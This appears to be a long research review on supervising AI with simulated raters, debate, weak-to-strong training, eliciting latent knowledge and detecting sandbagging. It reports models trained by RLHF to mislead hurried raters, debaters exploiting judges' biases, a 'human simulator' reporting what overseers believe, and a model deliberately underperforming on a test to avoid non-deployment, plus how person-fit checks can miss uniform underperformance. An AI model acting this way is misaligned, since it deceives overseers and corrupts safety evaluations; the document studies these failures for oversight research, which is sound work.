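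Simulating a rater and judging correctly call for different answers wherever people are wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts about the minimum wage on which the best models had disagreed with the human labels. In a significant portion of them, the human annotators were wrong, and a faithful simulated rater should have made the same mistakes.

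Validation studies usually check how well a model agrees with people, often with their majority verdict. As with the voting chess players, the majority verdict of a large group is nearly always right if people make different mistakes, so a model that never errs will agree with it almost perfectly without reproducing any of those mistakes. High agreement with the majority is therefore good evidence that a model judges accurately, but almost no evidence that it simulates human raters faithfully.

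Agreement can even be too high. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one human marker at a time with a language model, and for most of the 103 marking criteria, some combination of model and prompt did not lower agreement. But if markers really do disagree, a model that raises agreement is less like the marker it replaced. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of ten questions about online comments. On whether a comment was hate speech, agreement was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that on questions with no agreed answer, the more consistent a judge model was, the less its verdicts matched the spread of human answers.

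The best evidence that models can stand in for human raters comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with three trained PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models' disagreements were concentrated in texts that also divided the students. However, 165 crowd workers agreed with the students much less than the models did, so the models were a better substitute for trained coders than for the lay people developers often hire.

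Judge models' errors can be skewed even when their overall agreement with people is at the human level. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judge models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. But two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, so adding a second judge would not have caught those errors.

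### Adding noise to imitate disagreement

Dubois and colleagues wanted to develop training methods on cheap simulated feedback and have the results carry over to people, and they knew that agreement with human raters was not enough for this. GPT-4 with one prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 68% of the time, slightly more often than another crowdworker did (66%). But a single GPT-4 rater was too consistent. Its ratings differed from its own majority verdict about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

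They therefore created 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, and flipped a random 25% of the choices used for training. This raised the variation to 43%, a little above the human level.

The added variation mattered because of *over-optimisation*. A reward model only estimates what raters like, and a model trained hard against it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With real feedback, crowdworkers liked the trained model's answers more at first, then less as training continued. The varied simulated raters reproduced this rise and fall. The single GPT-4 rater did not reproduce the fall, so a researcher relying on it would have trained for too long.

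Across 11 systems, the rankings from simulation and from people correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that Dubois and colleagues had not trained. But the noisy simulated raters, though more faithful to people, were less useful for training. People preferred the model trained on the noisy ratings to a reference model 43% of the time, about the same as before this training (44%). The figure was 50% with ratings from the consistent GPT-4 rater and 55% with ratings from real people. A developer who just wants a better model may do better with a consistent judge, even though it simulates human raters less faithfully.

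### Why noise cannot replace people's own mistakes

Suppose real raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 60% of the time, but a well-informed simulated rater prefers it only 10% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, a reward model trained on many such choices scores the wrong answer higher than the correct one by

ln(p / (1 − p)),

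where p is the share of raters who prefer the wrong answer. A negative result means that the correct answer gets the higher score. If a share ε of the choices is flipped at random, p becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

| Rater | Prefers the wrong answer | Score gap | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | +0.41 | The wrong answer |
| Simulated rater | 10% | −2.20 | The correct answer |
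| Simulated rater, 25% of choices flipped | 30% | −0.85 | The correct answer |

A developer who tested a training method on the simulated raters would see the model become more truthful, but the same method would make the model more persuasive and less truthful when real people supplied the ratings.

Flipping any share of the choices below half, such as 25%, shrinks the gap but leaves the correct answer ahead. Getting 60% of simulated raters to prefer the wrong answer would require flipping 62.5% of the choices. That would also ruin the easy comparisons, cutting the share who prefer the better answer from 90% to 40%. Flipping pupils' answers at random had a similar limit in Balog and Bakken's reading test, where it matched the scores but not which questions were hard.

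Random errors average out over many ratings, and a model in training cannot learn to cause them. But if people tend to trust confident prose or invented statistics, the model can learn to produce those. AlpacaFarm could not have revealed this problem because it judged final success by raters' preferences, which successful persuasion improves. Over-optimisation differs in that it eventually makes raters like the answers less.

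Like people, AlpacaFarm's simulated raters systematically preferred longer answers. Simulated raters can therefore have human-like biases, but adding noise does not produce them.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. After training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one reading experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

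The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. This resembles what AI safety researchers call the "human simulator" problem, in which a model learns to predict what its raters will believe instead of what is true.

The reading results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model did not see the passage at all. When they repeated one reading experiment with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

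Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passage to simulate people without time to check a long text. But the people in their study did have the passage. It averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read a fifth of it in three minutes. That person would know more than a rater with no passage but less than one who had read all of it. A faithful simulated rater would need to see about as much as a hurried reader does, including whatever the reader chooses to look up.

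The programming experiment used a better simulated rater, which involved no language model. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues saw that people often checked a program by writing a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The programs' actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. The model trained on this reward often wrote programs that passed people's tests but failed more thorough ones. Chandna and colleagues found shortened inputs here too, in about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect. So it can help to copy how people check answers, as well as which answers they approve.

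### Weaker models as stand-in judges

Some of the most direct comparisons come from experiments on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. It is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

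In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. They then gave GPT-4o the same people's demographic details and beliefs and asked it to judge the claims. After a debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time and the simulated judges 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters knew whom they were addressing.

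Simulated judges gave the same verdict as their human counterparts in 66.1% of debates. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the simulated judges 77.3%, so they would have agreed 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency, which measures agreement beyond that level, was therefore only about 0.13. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and agreed with people 67.9% of the time, for an error consistency of about 0.24. Both values are rough because they are calculated from published averages, but the personas seem to have made GPT-4o more accurate and less like the people it was simulating. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as promising for supervising AI, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate judge.

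Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as stand-ins for people to save time and money. These judges reached better verdicts after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. They did clearly better with debate than without help only when the debaters could read an article that the judges could not see. Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating the work with human judges.

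Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges and weaker AI judges on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters. In some runs, the researchers told half the AI judges to hold a correct general view of the topic and the other half to hold a false one.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
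|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned views | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned views | 50.3% | 60.1% |

A researcher using only Gemma-3-4B would have concluded that debate does harm, while one using Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned views would have come fairly close to the human result. The models' results alone don't show which model to trust.

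Claude Sonnet 4's average with assigned views combines two groups with very different accuracy. Before the debate, it was right 91.4% of the time when assigned the correct view and 13.1% when assigned the false one, and the debate slightly widened the gap. Carro and colleagues note that the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons. Some judges may therefore have been balancing two instructions rather than changing their minds.

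Making a judge model weaker does not give it human weaknesses. Small models, like people, tend to approve wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that such approvals made up 60 to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges. But testing a training method on such judges can teach us about people only if the same wrong answers fool both.

### Finding the answers that fool people

Debaters can also deliberately exploit people's errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which devices worked.

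Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had six language models judge each debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to find promising debates, but it discards any trick that works on people and on none of the models, and those tricks are the most important ones for a safety test to find.

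Simulated raters can also have weaknesses that people lack or have to a lesser degree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which judge models favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers. A model trained on their ratings may learn to exploit these biases, which would raise its ratings.

Simulated raters are good enough for finding bugs in a training program, making a first comparison of methods, and spotting unclear cases. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two judge models disagreed, more than eight times the rate where the models agreed. But simulated raters aren't good enough to show that people can supervise a model safely, because safe supervision depends on which mistakes people make.

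To test whether simulated raters can stand in for people, researchers need to give both groups the same answers, information and time limit, then compare individual verdicts as well as majority verdicts. The answers should include persuasive wrong ones, and the most useful of these come from the model after training, when it may have learned what raters approve. Researchers also need to repeat the comparison as training continues, since a simulator that matched people on the old answers may not match them on the new ones.

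Detecting a large gap takes few ratings. If 50 different people each judge a different persuasive wrong answer and 60% approve, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the true approval rate is clearly above the simulated rater's 10%. Wen and colleagues paid at most $9 per judgment, so 50 judgments at their rates would cost no more than $450.

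## What happens when a strong model is trained on a weaker supervisor's labels?

A simulated pupil or rater should repeat the mistakes of the person it simulates. But when developers train a strong model on the judgments of less knowledgeable people, they want it to infer the task from the labels and do it as well as it can, without repeating the labellers' mistakes.

To study this problem before models outgrew their supervisors, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the supervisor). The supervisor first trains on true labels and then labels new examples, which are all the student sees. A second copy of the strong model trains on true labels, and its score is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

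PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. In nearly every combination, the student beat its supervisor. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap in some closely matched pairs but almost none with the smallest supervisors. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward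 model does, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, although this is the task for which developers rely most on human labels.

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training text, so the labels only have to show which part of that knowledge the developers want.

### How many mistakes the student copies

The PGR doesn't measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the student gets 72 right. The student might keep all 60 right answers, correct 12 of the mistakes and repeat the other 28. Or it might correct all 40 mistakes and make 28 new ones. The PGR is 0.6 either way, but the two models agree on 88 questions in the first case and on 32 in the second.

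Agreement is therefore worth measuring separately. A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 60 questions, so any agreement above 60 means the two share some errors. In all three tasks, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially where the supervisor was wrong. This is surprising because all the students trained on the supervisor's labels, and the larger ones had more capacity to memorise them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have trouble fitting a small model's errors from a limited number of examples.

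With more training, a student can still learn those errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

A better remedy was the *confidence loss*, an addition to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. The method slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because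 their own answers were less reliable.

A student may also encode correct answers that it does not give, much as Maia-2 encodes threats that it does not act on. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear probes on their models' internal states. On average, the probes were right 72% of the time before weak-to-strong training and 78% afterwards. The second figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the trained students' own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal states.

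### Why the kind of mistake matters

Suppose a supervisor gets 40% of its true-or-false labels wrong, at random. The student cannot tell which labels are wrong, so its best prediction of any label is the true answer. With enough examples, it could learn to be right every time. Now suppose the supervisor instead mislabels every question longer than 100 words, and 40% of questions are that long. The best prediction of the label on a long question is then the wrong answer, and a student that fits the labels perfectly is right only 60% of the time.

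Burns and colleagues tested both situations. When the supervisor used only some of the information available to the student, the student could reproduce its predictions exactly and barely improved on them. When they placed the same number of errors at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

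With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the labels would copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Theories of weak-to-strong training therefore have to explain what prevents a perfect copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by the advantage they assume the student has. In some, the student has more capacity than its supervisor. In others, it has different regularisation (penalties that keep a model from fitting every detail of its data) or its training is stopped early.

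Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation. They also showed how a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher while its own broader pretraining supplies harder ones that the teacher cannot capture. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes another mechanism, early stopping. The student first learns the simpler components of the teacher's predictions, and training ends before it has learned much of the remaining components, which contain many of the teacher's mistakes.

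These results show what can happen in simplified networks. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a less hopeful result. In its framework, training on weak labels does not lead to the true answer, no matter how much data is used, because the supervisor's bias remains.

### Reporting what the overseer would believe

Two years before the OpenAI experiments, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described how copying an overseer could become dangerous. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering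 internally.

The developers therefore train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They use people's answers as training data, in cases simple enough for people to judge. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the system's internal state implies, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

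| Case | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond safe, but the labeller misreads the video | Gone | Safe | Gone |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a picture of it | None | Gone | Safe |

The first two cases do not distinguish the two reporters, since both give the correct label. If the training data include a case like the third, the human simulator fits the data better. The fourth case is the one that matters, and people cannot label it reliably.

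A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how the simulator could get this reward by using the system's internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without becoming more truthful.

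Training a model on correct labels for easy cases may not improve its performance on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on the right answers to easy chess puzzles, with difficulty cut-offs between 800 and 1300 on the Lichess scale. The models generally improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500, but did no better than before, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models had no mistaken labels to copy, so they weren't simulating human errors, but the result shows that good performance on problems people can check doesn't guarantee the same on problems they can't.

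### Does poor acting make a human simulator unlikely?

A language model that can't pass for a ten-year-old when asked to might still learn to simulate its supervisor by accident. Most of the failures to imitate less capable people came from models following an instruction. In weak-to-strong training, every mistaken label is an example of the mistake, and training pushes the student towards repeating it. Chess networks learned weak players' moves from examples, without a description of how weak players think.

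Training on examples doesn't always teach a model to reproduce a person's errors. The simulated pupils of Scarlatos and colleagues seldom made the same error as the real pupil, even after training on tutoring conversations. The errors of an overseer who answers yes or no may be easier to reproduce, because each question has only one wrong answer, whereas a pupil can get a maths problem wrong in many ways.

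The model also doesn't need to imitate everything about the overseer. In the vault example, it only needs to learn that people believe the camera. It could follow that rule perfectly and still be unable to write a convincing remark in the overseer's voice. Overseer mistakes that the model can't predict act like random errors and do little harm. A model's failure to imitate the overseer convincingly is therefore reassuring only about complicated mistakes, and simple, systematic mistakes are more dangerous.

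Future models may also be better at copying people than these students were at copying small models. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not trained on text written by small models, whereas models that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

### Using a model of the supervisor's mistakes

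If a strong model can predict where its supervisor goes wrong, developers might use that to correct the labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods. One of the methods they found estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, then combines that with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model considers a statement 70% likely to be true, and the supervisor labels it false. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such statements, the probability that the statement is true becomes

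(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%,

so the corrected label is still "true". If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability drops to 21%.

This method recovered 0.78 of the gap on a set of chat preferences, and the agents' best method recovered 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached only 0.23. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time received a score calculated from the true labels, which nobody could provide for a task beyond human ability. The supervisor and student were also small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They think the model's own opinions were too weak in the form they extracted.

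Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a small model judged users' answers to one-digit additions and earned rewards for agreeing with wrong ones. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a level the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model had already accepted 47.4%, so the experiment mostly shows that the method can remove an existing fault, rather than stop the model from learning a new one. The method failed in three of nine runs.

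Other methods are more selective about what the student learns. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can already answer, and uses the strong model's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations to judge which labels are probably right, and keeps only those. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the difference between a better and a worse weak model, because copying a weak model directly would pull the student down to its level. The last two methods need the supervisor's internal states or exact probabilities, which developers don't have when the supervisor is a person.

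### Do small models make the right mistakes?

A small model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor only if a strong student can copy or correct its mistakes about as easily as it could a person's. The evidence so far is about how models' mistakes resemble one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency, κ, to tell different wrong answers apart. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability p that each model gives to every option o. The observed agreement on a question is

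Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

which is the chance that both models would choose the same option if each picked at random in those proportions. CAPA then corrects for chance in the same way as κ.

Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. The table gives average accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
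| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or student trained on true labels, whichever is right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. The last row shows that the supervisor correctly answered some questions that the student missed even after training on true labels, so the student's accuracy with true labels, the usual ceiling, is not a strict upper limit.

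To find the source of the gains, Goel and colleagues compared the student trained on weak labels with its supervisor and with a student trained on true labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, because of its own knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong, it scored 42.2%, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Part of that score may be chance, though, because two training runs of the same model often disagree on borderline questions.

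Students improved more on tasks where their errors had differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. As the exam questions showed, language models tend to resemble one another more than they resemble people, so experiments with small models as supervisors could underestimate how much a strong model would learn from equally accurate people. But if strong models are also better at predicting people's mistakes, they may copy more of them. The existing experiments don't show which effect is larger.

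Replacing human supervisors with stronger AI ones brings a different problem, because the AI supervisors may make the same mistakes as their students. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. The trend concerns models of similar ability, so it is compatible with large students agreeing less with small supervisors' errors.

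Shared errors limit what a group of AI supervisors can catch. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models used as judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. In Goel and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test.

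### Training on labels from people

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), one task was to judge which of two blog posts had a male author. Five people labeled the pairs and were right 60% of the time on test examples. Llama 3.1 70B reached about 80% when its prompt contained true labels, but scored lower when the prompt contained the human labels instead.

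This does not show that the model copied people's mistakes. The prompt contained only 48 labelled pairs, and 53.8% of the labels were right, barely better than chance, so they provided almost no information about the task.

The second comparison used far more data, about 2,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Training on human preferences gave 65.5% accuracy, while the researchers' method gave 68.0% without any human labels. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. But the correct answer in this test was the majority view of four people. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, so the test can't show whether the model learned to repeat it.

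Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared their labels with equally accurate ones with random errors, and the random errors did more harm. This seems to conflict with the finding that students can overcome random errors. One likely reason is that these models learned from examples in a prompt, which can't hold enough examples for random errors to cancel out. Also, the errors in a model's own labels are often ones it would have made anyway.

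Human labels are still needed, however. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing. That preference wasn't part of the model's concept of a good poem, so only human labels could have revealed it.

Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test in which third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Adults know the right answers to third-grade questions, so they could check whether a model trained on the children's labels had learned to answer correctly or to make the children's mistakes.

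## Can deliberate underperformance be recognised from the answers alone?

A model trained on weak labels may score low because it copied its supervisor's mistakes, but a model can also deliberately perform below its ability on an evaluation, which is called *sandbagging*. Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, partly to decide whether they are safe to release. A low score on such a test is reassuring only if it reflects the model's real ability.

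A developer might instruct or train a model to hold back so that it passes a safety test. A model might also hold back because a high score would interfere with its goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and call for better controls in research on both.

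Most work on detecting deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, uses models that researchers have told or trained to do badly. It shows what sandbagging can look like, but not how often models do it unasked. *Propensities Please* (2026) adds that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

### Aiming for a chosen score

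According to Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere, and that a model or its operators could set its score more or less at will. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that asked models for particular scores on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag.

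More recent models hit their targets less precisely. Gan, Liang and colleagues (*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, 2026) asked two leading models to score lower on 250 four-option reasoning questions.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
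| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

The sudden drop in accuracy between the 60% and 40% targets may have the same cause as the excessive strength of chess programs that always play the most likely move. The model received each question separately, and if it always makes the more likely choice, it will answer correctly whenever the target is above 50% and incorrectly whenever it is below.

Training gave much finer control. Gan and colleagues could set the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to within about two percentage points of the targets they tested.

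### Missing the wrong questions

A weak test-taker misses mostly hard questions. A strong model that wants to look weak therefore has to choose its mistakes well, and van der Weij and colleagues suggested comparing a model's accuracy on easy and hard questions. Item response theory, which *SMART* used to train simulated pupils, gives a way to do this. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item is

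P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Researchers estimate both numbers from many test-takers' answers.

Take five items with difficulties from −2 to 2, all with a discrimination of 1, and a test-taker of ability 0.

| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
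|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The probability of passing the three easiest items and failing the other two is

0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 0.21.

The probability of passing the three hardest and failing the two easiest is

0.12 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0005.

Both test-takers score 3 out of 5, but the first pattern of answers is about 400 times as probable as the second (e⁶ ≈ 403). This ratio is the same at every ability level because both patterns contain three passes, so a change in ability multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. An evaluator can therefore see that the second pattern is odd without knowing the model's true ability.

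A *person-fit* statistic measures how well a person's answers fit the ability estimated from them. A common one, l_z, is the number of standard deviations by which the log-probability of the answers lies above or below the average for test-takers of that ability. In the example, l_z is 0.9 for the first pattern and −4.5 for the second. Examiners use such statistics to find people who cheated or answered carelessly.

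Gan and colleagues tested whether a model that lowers its score also makes the mistakes a weaker model would make. They compared their trained model with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, setting the larger model to roughly the same accuracy and dividing the questions into three groups by difficulty.

| Questions | Qwen3.5-4B, normal | Qwen3.5-4B, score lowered | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
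| Easy | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| Medium | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Hard | 62% | 41% | 15% |
| All | 89% | 75% | 73% |

The lowered model did slightly worse than the small one on the easy questions and far better on the hard ones. Its errors were less closely related to difficulty than the small model's. They were still more closely related to it than they would have been if Gan and colleagues had removed correct answers at random, as Balog and Bakken did with simulated pupils.

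This was not true when the models had to write instructions for software tools instead of picking a letter. On that task, the lowered model's errors closely matched the small model's in difficulty and type. Gan and colleagues confirmed this in only one family of models, but it means an evaluator can't count on a sandbagging model's errors to differ from those of a weaker model.

Reading individual mistakes would not have helped much either. Two people sorted 740 of the models' answers into categories such as calculation errors and misunderstandings. On the reasoning questions, the deliberately underperforming model made each kind of error about as often as the small model did.

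### Holding back on some questions or on all of them

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested person-fit on models that had been told they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They used 196 items from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so "ability" here means a tendency to refuse. The instructions made the models look safer than they were. Exaggerating safety in this way is a kind of sandbagging, but it differs from failing knowledge questions on purpose.

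Some models received the instruction for every item. Others received it only for the kind of harm they were worst at refusing, or followed it only when a certain phrase appeared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worded the instruction in three ways: plainly, as a role to play, and with an incentive. They set the cut-off so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| When the model was overcautious | Plain | Role | Incentive |
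|---|---|---|---|
| On one kind of harm | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| After a certain phrase | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| On every item | 18% | 20% | 70% |

Each figure is the share of runs that person-fit flagged, out of only 10 or 11. The 18% and 20% are two runs each and barely exceed the false-alarm rate.

Person-fit statistics detect selective caution well because the model's answers fit one ability level on some items and a different level on the rest. If a model is equally overcautious on every item, its answers look like those of a naturally more cautious model, so the pattern doesn't seem unusual.

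To catch this second kind, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remeasured each model's ability with 40 items and compared the result with an earlier measurement. Caution on every item typically raised the estimate by 1.69, enough to raise the chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The comparison flagged 84% of these runs, and the two tests together caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind.

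A new model has no earlier record to compare with, though, and new models are the ones evaluators most need to test before release. A developer could supply results from an earlier stage of training, but the model might have been deliberately underperforming then too.

False alarms also matter if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and the tests catch 95% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, they would flag about 48 that sandbag and 95 that don't, so about two in three flags would be wrong. The real rate of false alarms could be higher, since either test can raise one.

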